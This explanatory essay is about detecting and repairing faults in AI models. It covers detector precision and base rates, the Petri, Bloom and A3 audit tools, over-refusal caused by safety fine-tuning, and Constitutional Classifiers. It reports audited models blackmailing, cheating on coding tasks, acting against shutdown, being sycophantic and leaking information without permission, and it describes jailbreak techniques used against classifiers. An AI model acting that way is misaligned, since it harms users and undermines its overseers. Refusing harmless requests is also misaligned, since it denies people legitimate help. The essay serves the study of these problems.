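# Finding faults in AI models and repairing them: why a repair needs more precision than a search

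## What a false alarm costs and what a wrong change costs

Much of the technical work in AI safety consists of finding faults in trained models and removing them. To find faults, a developer might use automated red-teaming, in which one program sends a model thousands of test requests, many of them built to provoke bad behaviour, and another program flags the replies that look wrong. If a flagged reply turns out to be harmless, somebody reads it, finds nothing wrong and moves on. To remove a fault, the developer might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on extra examples, such as correct replies to the requests it handled badly. Fine-tuning on a mistaken diagnosis changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

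Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular text. Fine-tuning changes the weights. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property from the activations, such as whether a message describes an emergency. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without changing the weights.

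A *finding* is a possible fault that a tool or a person has reported but nobody has confirmed. A *repair* is any change to a model, its training or its instructions that is meant to remove a fault. The field's vocabulary already reflects this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and the definition doesn't cover what a developer then does about a vulnerability.

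In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to automate much of this work. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described a four-year programme, using a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend). The announcement promised automated search for problematic behaviour and for problems in a model's internal workings, but not automatic fixes. A forum post that followed, *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, guessed that OpenAI would also try to "patch" faults as they were detected. The post cited experiments in which an edit to one fact in a model also took effect in contexts where it wasn't wanted.

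### Rare faults and false alarms

A detector makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a sound case that it flags as faulty, and a false negative is a faulty case that it does not flag. Recall is the share of faulty cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually faulty, so it matters most to whoever has to read the flags. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the fault is among all the cases examined.

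Suppose a company runs a detector over a million conversations, 100 of them bad. The detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which sounds good. It catches 95 of the bad conversations and misses 5. But there are 999,900 sound conversations, and 1% of those is 9,999. The reviewers receive 10,094 flags, of which 95 are real, so precision is 0.94%. In general, for a base rate π:

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

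Laboratory tests tend to hide this, because researchers often build test sets that are half faulty and half sound. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had language models judge whether a reply contained a covert attempt to influence the user. One category was excessive caution that steers people away from legitimate topics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 99% recall and 82% precision in that category on a half-and-half test set when it was told exactly what to look for. By the formula, its precision would drop to about 19% at a base rate of 5%. Because precision depends on the base rate, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports it at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% as well as for a balanced test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that have to predict misbehaviour, uses a base rate of 8%. At that rate, a detector with 90% recall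 and a 10% false-positive rate would be right about only 44% of its flags.

Researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random faulty case above a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because AUROC compares one faulty case with one sound case, it doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than true ones when faults are rare. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four small open models to state their confidence after every step of a mathematical solution. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the stated confidence separated wrong steps from sound ones with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561, which is close to guessing. At the step containing their first error, the models still stated an average confidence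 above 95%.

### How sure to be before acting

Precision of 0.94% sounds hopeless, but whether it is depends on what happens to a flag. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is real, *B* the gain from acting on a real fault and *C* the loss from acting on a false one, both measured against doing nothing. Acting then brings in *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

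The rule comes from medicine, where researchers proposed it in 1975 to help doctors decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it. The benefit is the difference treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm is the difference it makes to one who does not. The threshold is 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same expression rearranged. Clinicians have not widely adopted the calculation, and their thresholds in practice differ from the ones it gives, but they do weigh harm against benefit by intuition. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

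In the example of the million conversations, if a review costs 1 and a catch is worth 1,000, the precision threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The flags' precision is about nine times that, and reviewing them all costs about 10,000 and gains 95,000. If each flag instead led straight to a change in the model, and a wrong change cost 9,000, the threshold would be 9,000/10,000, or 90%. Acting on the raw flags would then gain 95,000 and lose about 90 million. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the detector could raise only about 11 false alarms in the million conversations, a false-positive rate of roughly one in 95,000.

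Further checks have to close that gap. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a doctor who can treat, withhold treatment or order another test, and derives the range of probabilities in which testing is the best choice. For AI findings, a second check as good as the original detector, with independent errors, would raise precision from 0.94% to about 47%, and a third would raise it to about 99%, which is one reason developers arrange detectors in cascades. Independent errors are hard to get, though, because a reply that misleads one classifier may well mislead the next.

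Theron measured the same threshold in language models. The experiment inserted a tag after a step in a solution, stating that the model was only 10% confident. The model had instructions to re-examine its work whenever confidence fell below 50%. The tag sometimes led to a correct answer after a wrong step, but it also sometimes led the model to throw away good work after a sound one. The table gives both effects in percentage points, relative to a tag stating 95% confidence, and the precision a monitor would need for the intervention to break even.

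| Model | Gain on wrong steps | Loss on sound steps | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |

The same intervention needs four times as much precision in one model as in another. Phi-4's loss was not statistically significant, so its low threshold is the least certain of the four. Mistral's threshold is high mainly because the tag corrected so few errors, even though Mistral's loss on sound steps was only half of Llama's. Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each step, a solution whose first error comes at step six has a 23% chance of being interrupted needlessly before that step.

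### A true diagnosis can still get a damaging repair

"Precision" has two easily confused senses in discussions of repairs. It can mean that the detector has correctly identified a real fault, or that the change affects only its target. Better detectors make the diagnosis more likely to be correct, but they do not prevent collateral damage, which is behaviour that was correct before a repair and is wrong after it.

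In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested how far a repair reaches once the fault has been diagnosed. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given real, usable help with a harmful request, and checked each by hand. For each case they generated 19 variants of the harmful request (paraphrases, translations, misspellings and so on) and 10 harmless requests, half of which copied the harmful request's structure and half its alarming words. A good repair makes the model refuse the harmful variants and still answer the harmless requests. They then tried four steering methods on models from this collection. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, could stay almost unchanged while the repaired models refused many of the harmless requests. A developer who looked only at the MMLU score would have missed this over-refusal. The gap between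 diagnosis and repair was even wider in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), where probes detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.982, but one form of steering fixed fewer than half of the model's misses and broke more than half of its correct detections.

In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2018), the health economists Felder and Mayrhofer point out that the classic threshold covers only the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, and they add the chance that the treatment fails. For a simple version that applies to repairs, let *p* be the chance that the diagnosis is right, *G* the value of removing the fault, *s* the chance that the change removes it, and *D* the collateral damage, which occurs whether or not the diagnosis was right. The repair is worth making when *p* × *s* × *G* exceeds *D*. If *G* is 10,000, *D* is 9,000 and the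 change always works, the threshold is the same 90% as before. If the change works only eight times in ten, the expected gain is at most 8,000 against damage of 9,000, so the repair is not worth making even when the diagnosis is certain.

### What makes a wrong change expensive

The 9,000 in the example is invented, but there is good reason to expect a large number, because a reviewer's mistake affects one conversation, whereas a change to a model reaches all its users at once. On a service that answers 100 million harmless requests a day, a repair that spoils one answer in a thousand produces 100,000 bad answers.

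The damage can also go unnoticed unless somebody thinks to test the affected behaviour or users complain, whereas a competent person will recognise a false alarm on reading the flagged case. And retraining is hard to undo. A company that has kept the old weights can go back to them, but it would lose any improvements it has since trained on top of the faulty change. If it has published the faulty weights for download, it cannot recall the copies.

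Some repairs are easy to reverse. Many developers put a standing instruction before each conversation, and they can withdraw a bad one by deleting a sentence. Instructions may also disturb the model's other behavior less while they are in place. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared ways of making a model's factual answers agree across languages, and checked how each affected answers to ordinary questions that had needed no correction. Prompting changed those answers only mildly, while steering changed them by far the most, often for the worse. This is only one task, and a badly worded instruction can do a lot of harm, but a change that is easy to reverse has a smaller *C*. If a wrong instruction loses 50 and a right one gains 1,000, a developer should try an instruction whenever the probability that it is right is above about 5%.

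The size of *C* also depends on where the change is made. A repair to a private copy of a model uses only computing time and some staff hours, however bad the repair turns out to be. Most of *C* arises on release, so the natural place for a gate, a test that a change must pass before the developer keeps or releases it, is just before release. The test is more informative if it is held out, meaning that nobody used it while developing the repair.

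### The case for detection, and some objections

False alarms do little harm, and this is part of a wider argument that the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) makes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He argues that detection matters more than prevention, by which he chiefly means training a model to refuse dangerous requests. He cites a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who credited the alarm rather than the lock with keeping burglars out. Someone serious about building a weapon will not give up after a refusal. Many questions also have both harmless and dangerous uses. If 90% of the people who ask a certain biology question have good reasons and 10% do not, the model often cannot tell them apart from the question alone. An attacker also has to get past a refusal only once but must escape detection on every query. If a detector catches just 30% of dangerous queries, someone who needs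 ten of them has a 97% chance of being caught at least once. This assumes that the catches are independent, which they would not be if the attacker found a wording that the detector always misses.

Barak adds that a developer can set a low threshold for flags, because a flag does not degrade the model and takes only the resources needed to investigate it. This is the small *C* in the review example. He is writing more about dangerous users than faulty models, but he makes a similar distinction about tools for examining a model's internals. He doubts that they will become reliable enough for steering or monitoring, but still values them for diagnosis.

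At five minutes each, however, reviewing the 10,094 flags would take one person about 21 working weeks. A team with time for 1,000 of them, picked at random, would find nine or ten of the 95 real cases. The cost of 1 per review holds only while reviewers have time to spare. It also leaves out the privacy of the people whose conversations they read, a tension Barak acknowledges. And it doesn't apply when a classifier blocks requests without human review, because a false alarm then means that a user is wrongly refused.

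A more basic objection is that missing a fault may be the worst error. If the value of catching a fault rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 while the harm from a wrong change stays at 9,000, the threshold for making the change falls from 90% to 0.9%. The detector's raw flags, 0.94% of which are correct, just clear it. So a repair needs more precision than a search only when the fault is not too harmful compared with a wrong repair. Reducing false alarms can also increase misses. When Srivastav and colleagues' judges had to look for covert influence without knowing its type, the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% of sound replies and missed 27% of faulty ones, while GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 19% and missed 20%.

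Delay can also do harm. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold for treatment varies with the patient's condition, because withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill. A fault in a released model also keeps doing harm while its developer runs another round of checks, so an extra check is worthwhile only if the wrong changes it prevents would have done more harm than the wait.

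## From an automated red-team finding to a fine-tuned fix: Petri, Bloom and A3

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published tools for both the search and the repair. Petri and Bloom look for misbehaviour in a model, and A3 starts from one example of misbehaviour and fine-tunes the model to stop behaving that way. All three are largely automated, so a mistake made during the search can end up in the training data before anyone has looked at it.

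### How Petri and Bloom search

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of a situation to try, such as an AI agent that oversees a fictional company's email and gets a chance to blackmail someone. A language model called the auditor then simulates that situation for the model under test, called the target. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, speaks as the user, and invents tools and their outputs. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. Another language model, the judge, scores the finished transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy), and a person reviews the most worrying transcripts.

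The first release came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number to 181. Two auditors ran every seed on each target and three judges scored every transcript, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores per target. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so that people outside the company will trust the results.

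Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which Petri's third version incorporates, measures how common a single behaviour is. It works in four stages. A model first reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an instance. It then invents scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, acts them out with the target, and passes the transcripts to a judge, which scores each from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. A typical user runs Petri first to discover that a model sometimes does something odd, then runs Bloom to find out how often.

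### How often the judges are wrong

Bloom's developers compared the scores from its judge, Claude Opus 4.1, with their own hand labels for 40 transcripts. The rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. They also gave ten models secret instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering users or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Bloom scored nine of the ten clearly higher than the same models without the instructions. The exception was the model told to promote itself. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

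These results are good, but they don't give a false-positive rate. The 40 transcripts covered the whole range of scores, whereas most transcripts in a real search show no fault. The developers had also refined the judge's instructions using the mistakes made by the Claude models that did best.

Red-teaming research has more direct counts. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 replies. The replies came from two older open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, under an attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. One of the researchers labelled every reply and judged 48 harmful, a base rate of 4.6%. The best evaluator, GPT-4o with written criteria for harm, scored 0.81 for agreement with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The worst scored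 0.21. The published error counts are enough to work out recall and precision for four of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | Sound replies flagged (of 992) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 22% |

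Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story in which pirates demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge passed it as parody. Other flags were plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama-3's replies that human labelers had judged acceptable, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons. The service scores only the reply, not the request, and a refusal to explain bomb-making still mentions bombs. Training a model on those flags would penalize it for refusing.

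There was only one human annotator, and Wan and colleagues treat the labels as one reference point rather than the truth. People also misapply criteria. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human annotator checked three narrow judges on ten audits each. One judge agreed with the annotator on only seven of the ten audits, which the study attributes to the annotator misreading the scoring rules.

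The worst figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked four safety judges against 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. But a fifth judge had already flagged every reply in the collection, which removed the easy refusals that any judge gets right. The experiment therefore measures how well a second judge separates a first judge's true flags from its false ones, not how judges do on ordinary output. A cascade of detectors needs the second judge to do this well, and here it added almost nothing. The judges' errors were also correlated, and one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on the replies that all the others had got wrong.

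A search can also find the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. One of the attacks in that audit, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as a success if the judge flags any of the replies. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, it would flag about ten in 10,000 even from a model that never misbehaved. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards.

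Judges miss things too, sometimes for trivial reasons. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of the replies could raise a judge's false-negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) report in *Safer or Luckier?* that judges which agree more with human labels are not necessarily less sensitive to such superficial features, and that larger models are not always better.

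Most of these experiments used small or older judges on single replies. Petri's current judges are far more capable, but the auditor also causes some of their false alarms.

### Flags that the auditor causes

*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes a search for sabotage by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge in 160 audits, half using ordinary Petri and half using a detailed scenario plan written in advance. Some transcripts looked bad at first. In one, Gemini left out a test score that would have triggered a safety threshold, but a closer reading showed that the rules allowed it to exclude the outlier and that it had disclosed doing so. After several rounds of checking by other models and by hand, no clear case of sabotage remained. The write-up reports a "high false-positive rate", and in ordinary Petri, audits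 were often flagged because the auditor had nudged Gemini towards sabotage. Models did the first round of filtering, so they may have discarded a real case before any person saw it.

A target may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would mistake the audit for real use half the time. On coding tasks, the judge did so 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code to copy from. The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the tasks, which is some reassurance about the earlier results, though only for one model and one kind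 of misbehaviour.

Some scenarios look like tests however well the auditor stages them. In a test where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the rate stayed near zero with real tools and code, and rose to only 15% with a more careful description of the situation. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar result for sycophancy audits, where individual messages became harder to tell from real ones but whole conversations did not.

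### Why the search goes wide first

Anthropic's *Petri* justifies accepting coarse scores on the grounds that a team that can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. A reader can dismiss a false flag, but if Petri never tries the scenario that exposes a fault, later checks by Bloom or a human reader will have nothing to examine. Precision can come later, from reading and from further tests of the behaviours that look real.

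Attempts to make the search more precise also tend to narrow it. The auditor worked from sabotage blueprints that ruled out nudging, and it produced fewer candidates, though those that survived checking were more worrying. For version 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible moves, and also edited the seeds. The two changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. They also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous, and some targets failed to notice them. Those targets produced clean transcripts regardless of how they would have behaved if they had noticed the opportunities.

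Even a correct flag doesn't show exactly what the fault is. In Petri's first trials, models reported their fictional employers' wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Anthropic then varied the scenario one element at a time. The models reported more often when their instructions gave them a lot of freedom and when the company's leaders were complicit. They sometimes reported even harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. A repair based only on the first transcript might have taught a model to keep quiet about all wrongdoing, even though part of the fault was that it couldn't tell wrongdoing from normal business. A3 automates this kind of follow-up.

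### From one bad example to a training set

Zhang, Sleight and Benton published the tool *A3* in March 2026 through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It starts from a single example of a model behaving badly, typically one that an auditing tool has found, and works in three stages.

A3 first estimates how far the fault extends. A model analyses the example and forms a hypothesis about why the query worked. It then proposes further hypotheses, each describing a category of queries that might trigger the same behaviour and differing from an earlier one by at most two changes of topic or structure. For every hypothesis, Bloom generates 20 harmful queries, and A3 replaces the harmful elements to produce 20 harmless counterparts. The target model responds to them all. When A3 writes the next hypothesis, it has the results showing which earlier ones produced failures and which produced needless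 refusals. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses yield 50 to 60 categories, or roughly 1,000 to 1,200 harmful queries and as many harmless ones.

A3 then splits the data into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final test. The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses. The final test uses hypotheses that aren't in the training set, often the most unusual or complicated ones. These out-of-distribution cases test whether the model has learned something more general than the categories it trained on.

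In the last stage, an agent fine-tunes the target up to 30 times in these experiments. It uses a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. After each run, the agent uses the results to pick new settings, including the learning rate, the weight given to each hypothesis, and the proportion of ordinary training data. This ordinary data pairs general requests with the target's own earlier answers. It is there to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new behaviour.

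The harmless counterparts show the model when the fix should not apply. For sycophancy, the harmful query is a conversation in which the user wrongly rejects a correct answer, and the model should stick to that answer. In the harmless version, the model's first answer was wrong and the user is right to object. A model trained only on the first kind could score perfectly by never admitting a mistake. For political neutrality, where the fault is taking sides, the counterparts are factual and apolitical questions that the model should answer without hedging. For "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks for getting round a model's refusals, the counterparts use the same tricks to ask for something innocent.

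A3 also uses the counterparts to measure the rate of false refusals, meaning the share of harmless queries on which the model is overly defensive. It tries to minimize this rate while keeping the failure rate on harmful queries below 5% and the loss on general capability tests to at most 1 point. Those tests may not be able to detect so small a loss.

### What A3 achieved

The main target was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Its score fell from 68% to 42% on an outside test of sycophancy and rose from 45.7% to 70.4% on an outside test of political neutrality, where higher is better. Capability barely changed. After the sycophancy repair, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, went from 52.9% to 52.4%, each plus or minus about 2.5 points.

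On A3's own out-of-distribution sycophancy cases, the repaired model failed 5.3% of the time, just missing the 5% target, and was overly defensive on 1.1% of the harmless cases. The test set covers only a tenth of the hypotheses, which is five or six, with perhaps 100 to 120 harmful queries, so 5.3% is about six failures and can't be distinguished from 5%. The gap between 5.3% and the 42% on the outside test matters more. The two tests define and score sycophancy differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the repair worked much better on the kinds of faults A3 had generated than on faults collected by others.

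Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with a simpler recipe for training a model to resist nesting jailbreaks. The recipe generates ten times as many queries as it needs, keeps the tenth that draw the worst replies, rewrites those replies and trains on them. It never adjusts its queries or its data mix in response to results. The resulting model still failed on 19% of the harmful validation queries and wrongly refused 8.3% of the harmless ones. On the out-of-distribution queries, it failed on 12.7% and wrongly refused 0.9%. In the sycophancy experiment, fine-tuning Qwen on a published sycophancy dataset raised its failure rate above where it had started.

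Training settings that work for one model can severely damage another's performance. When the researchers applied fixed settings hand-tuned for Qwen to Llama-3.1-8B, with a random data mix, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten options. A3's search avoided this by giving 85% of the training budget to ordinary data. That left 15% for the repair, and the failure rate fell by only slightly more than 2 percentage points. For such models, the researchers recommend mixing safety examples into the original training instead of adding them afterwards.

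The procedure doesn't test whether the original example was really a fault. Low failure rates can expose a fluke, since similar queries will mostly produce sound replies, but they can't expose a mistaken standard. Suppose a judge has flagged the pirate story as disinformation and A3 starts from there. It would write hypotheses about comic fake news, label the matching queries harmful, and find that the target "fails" on nearly all of them. The judge in these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4, is told whether each query is unsafe and what the right response would be. This makes its verdicts more consistent, but it also means the judge will apply a mistaken label. The repaired model would refuse to write satire and still pass A3's tests, unless some of the harmless counterparts happened to be satire. A person who read the first transcript would probably have noticed the mistake within a minute and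 stopped the process.

### How a narrow finding turns into over-refusal

A true finding can do similar damage if it is unrepresentative. Red-teaming collects the requests that get past a model's defences, and many of these share long role-play set-ups, invented characters and hypothetical framings. If every role-play request in the training data ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse role-play as well as harm, because the data gives it no way to tell the two apart. The error appears only when someone makes a harmless role-play request, such as a novelist asking for help with a villain.

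Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured this on two small Llama models. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreak requests, drew 64 replies to each from the model they meant to repair, and had three judges vote on every reply. They kept the requests that drew both harmful and safe replies, about 2,400 in all, and fine-tuned the model on half of them to imitate its own safe replies. In a second version, they alternated the same requests with an equal number of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful reply.

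| Model and training data | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before the repair | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half of the pool | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half plus harmless requests | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus harmless requests | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B before the repair | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
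| Hardest half of the pool | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Hardest half plus harmless requests | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half plus harmless requests | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Across both models and two test sets, training on harmful requests alone raised refusals of jailbreak-like harmless requests from 14–22% to 74–94%. Adding harmless examples lowered these refusals to 30–72%, but raised the share of attacks that got through by 2 to 6 percentage points. Fine-tuning as such does not account for the increase in refusals, because training the 8B model on the same number of ordinary harmless requests raised refusals of jailbreak-like ones by only 8 to 10 points, compared with about 60 for the hardest half of the pool.

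The hardest half contains the requests that most often drew harmful replies, which are the ones a red team would report first. With harmless examples mixed in, training on this half stopped more attacks than training on a random half, but the resulting model also refused 11 to 19 points more of the harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Gupta, Shah and Zhang suggest that the hardest requests push a model towards refusing anything that looks similar, while a broader selection teaches finer distinctions. If they are right, a developer who trains only on the most alarming findings will get more over-refusal than one who also includes the mild ones.

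Repeated sampling did protect this experiment against random judge errors. If the judges' vote wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, independently each time, a request that never drew a harmful reply would still have a 47% chance of getting at least one false flag in 64 tries and entering the pool. But a request needed about six flags to enter the hardest half for the 8B model, and the chance of six false ones is around one in 20,000. Sampling more replies is an easy way to raise precision before training, but it fails when a judge makes the same mistake every time, as OpenAI Moderation tends to with refusals that mention bombs.

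When jailbreak attempts are rare, both repairs would add so many refusals of harmless requests for each attack stopped that few developers would release either model. Suppose one request in a thousand is a jailbreak attempt, the rest are ordinary harmless requests, and the rates from the tests of the 8B model hold for both. Out of a million requests, training on the hardest half alone would stop 94 attacks that used to succeed and add about 275,000 refusals of harmless requests, or 2,900 for each attack stopped. Training that also included the harmless examples would stop 64 attacks and add about 98,000 refusals, or 1,500 for each.

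Over-refusal on this scale isn't inevitable. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Separate classifiers can still block harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledges for the later Fable 5.1. Those prompts also differ from the harmless but jailbreak-like requests that the small Llama models often refused. Even the best of the mixed Llama models refused 30% of these requests on one test set and 40% on the other, up from 22% and 20% before the repair.

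## Classifiers that block requests on live traffic

Fine-tuning a model on attacks that succeeded can make it refuse harmless requests, and may not stop the next attack. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that in early experiments at Anthropic the protection from such training did not carry over reliably, for instance from text to code. They turned instead to classifiers, separate models that read a conversation and cut it off when it looks dangerous. This does not change the guarded model's weights. But nobody reviews a flag before it takes effect, so every false alarm blocks a harmless request.

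### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned from Claude models. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. The system is mainly meant to block universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer most questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical or biological weapons.

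The training data comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules naming forbidden and permitted topics. The chemical-weapons version forbids purifying restricted chemicals and permits explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests and replies on each topic, and the developers then translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples to produce more. Examples of permitted topics improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold for blocking to keep refusals down, so it misses more attacks.

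Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and they spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which ruled out releasing it.

Better training data and new thresholds brought refusals down to 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms for a version limited to chemical weapons, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

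Classifiers that block harmless requests mostly affect people who work near the forbidden topic. In a set of 1,000 user conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers' false-positive rate was 26% on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 1.5% on the easier chemistry questions in MMLU. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives.

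### Reading the request and the reply together

Attackers could still scatter a harmful request through innocent text, or get the model to answer in substitutions that look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed both weaknesses in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it, and in the final system they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. The probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations the guarded model already produces.

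The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
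| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design refused 0.05% of real traffic. In a like-for-like comparison, that is about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They instead compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. The final design refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Its big advantage is that it needs little extra compute, which Anthropic puts at about 1% on top of running the model.

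The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. At the third design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding one in the final design doesn't show that it is harder to break. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The final design's refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic but doesn't act on the scores. This is a useful test before launch because it exposes false alarms before they affect anyone. The refusal rate alone doesn't give the precision, which also depends on the base rate of harmful exchanges. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful and the system caught them all, only a fifth of its 500 refusals would be correct.

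### Why the first stage can be wrong so often

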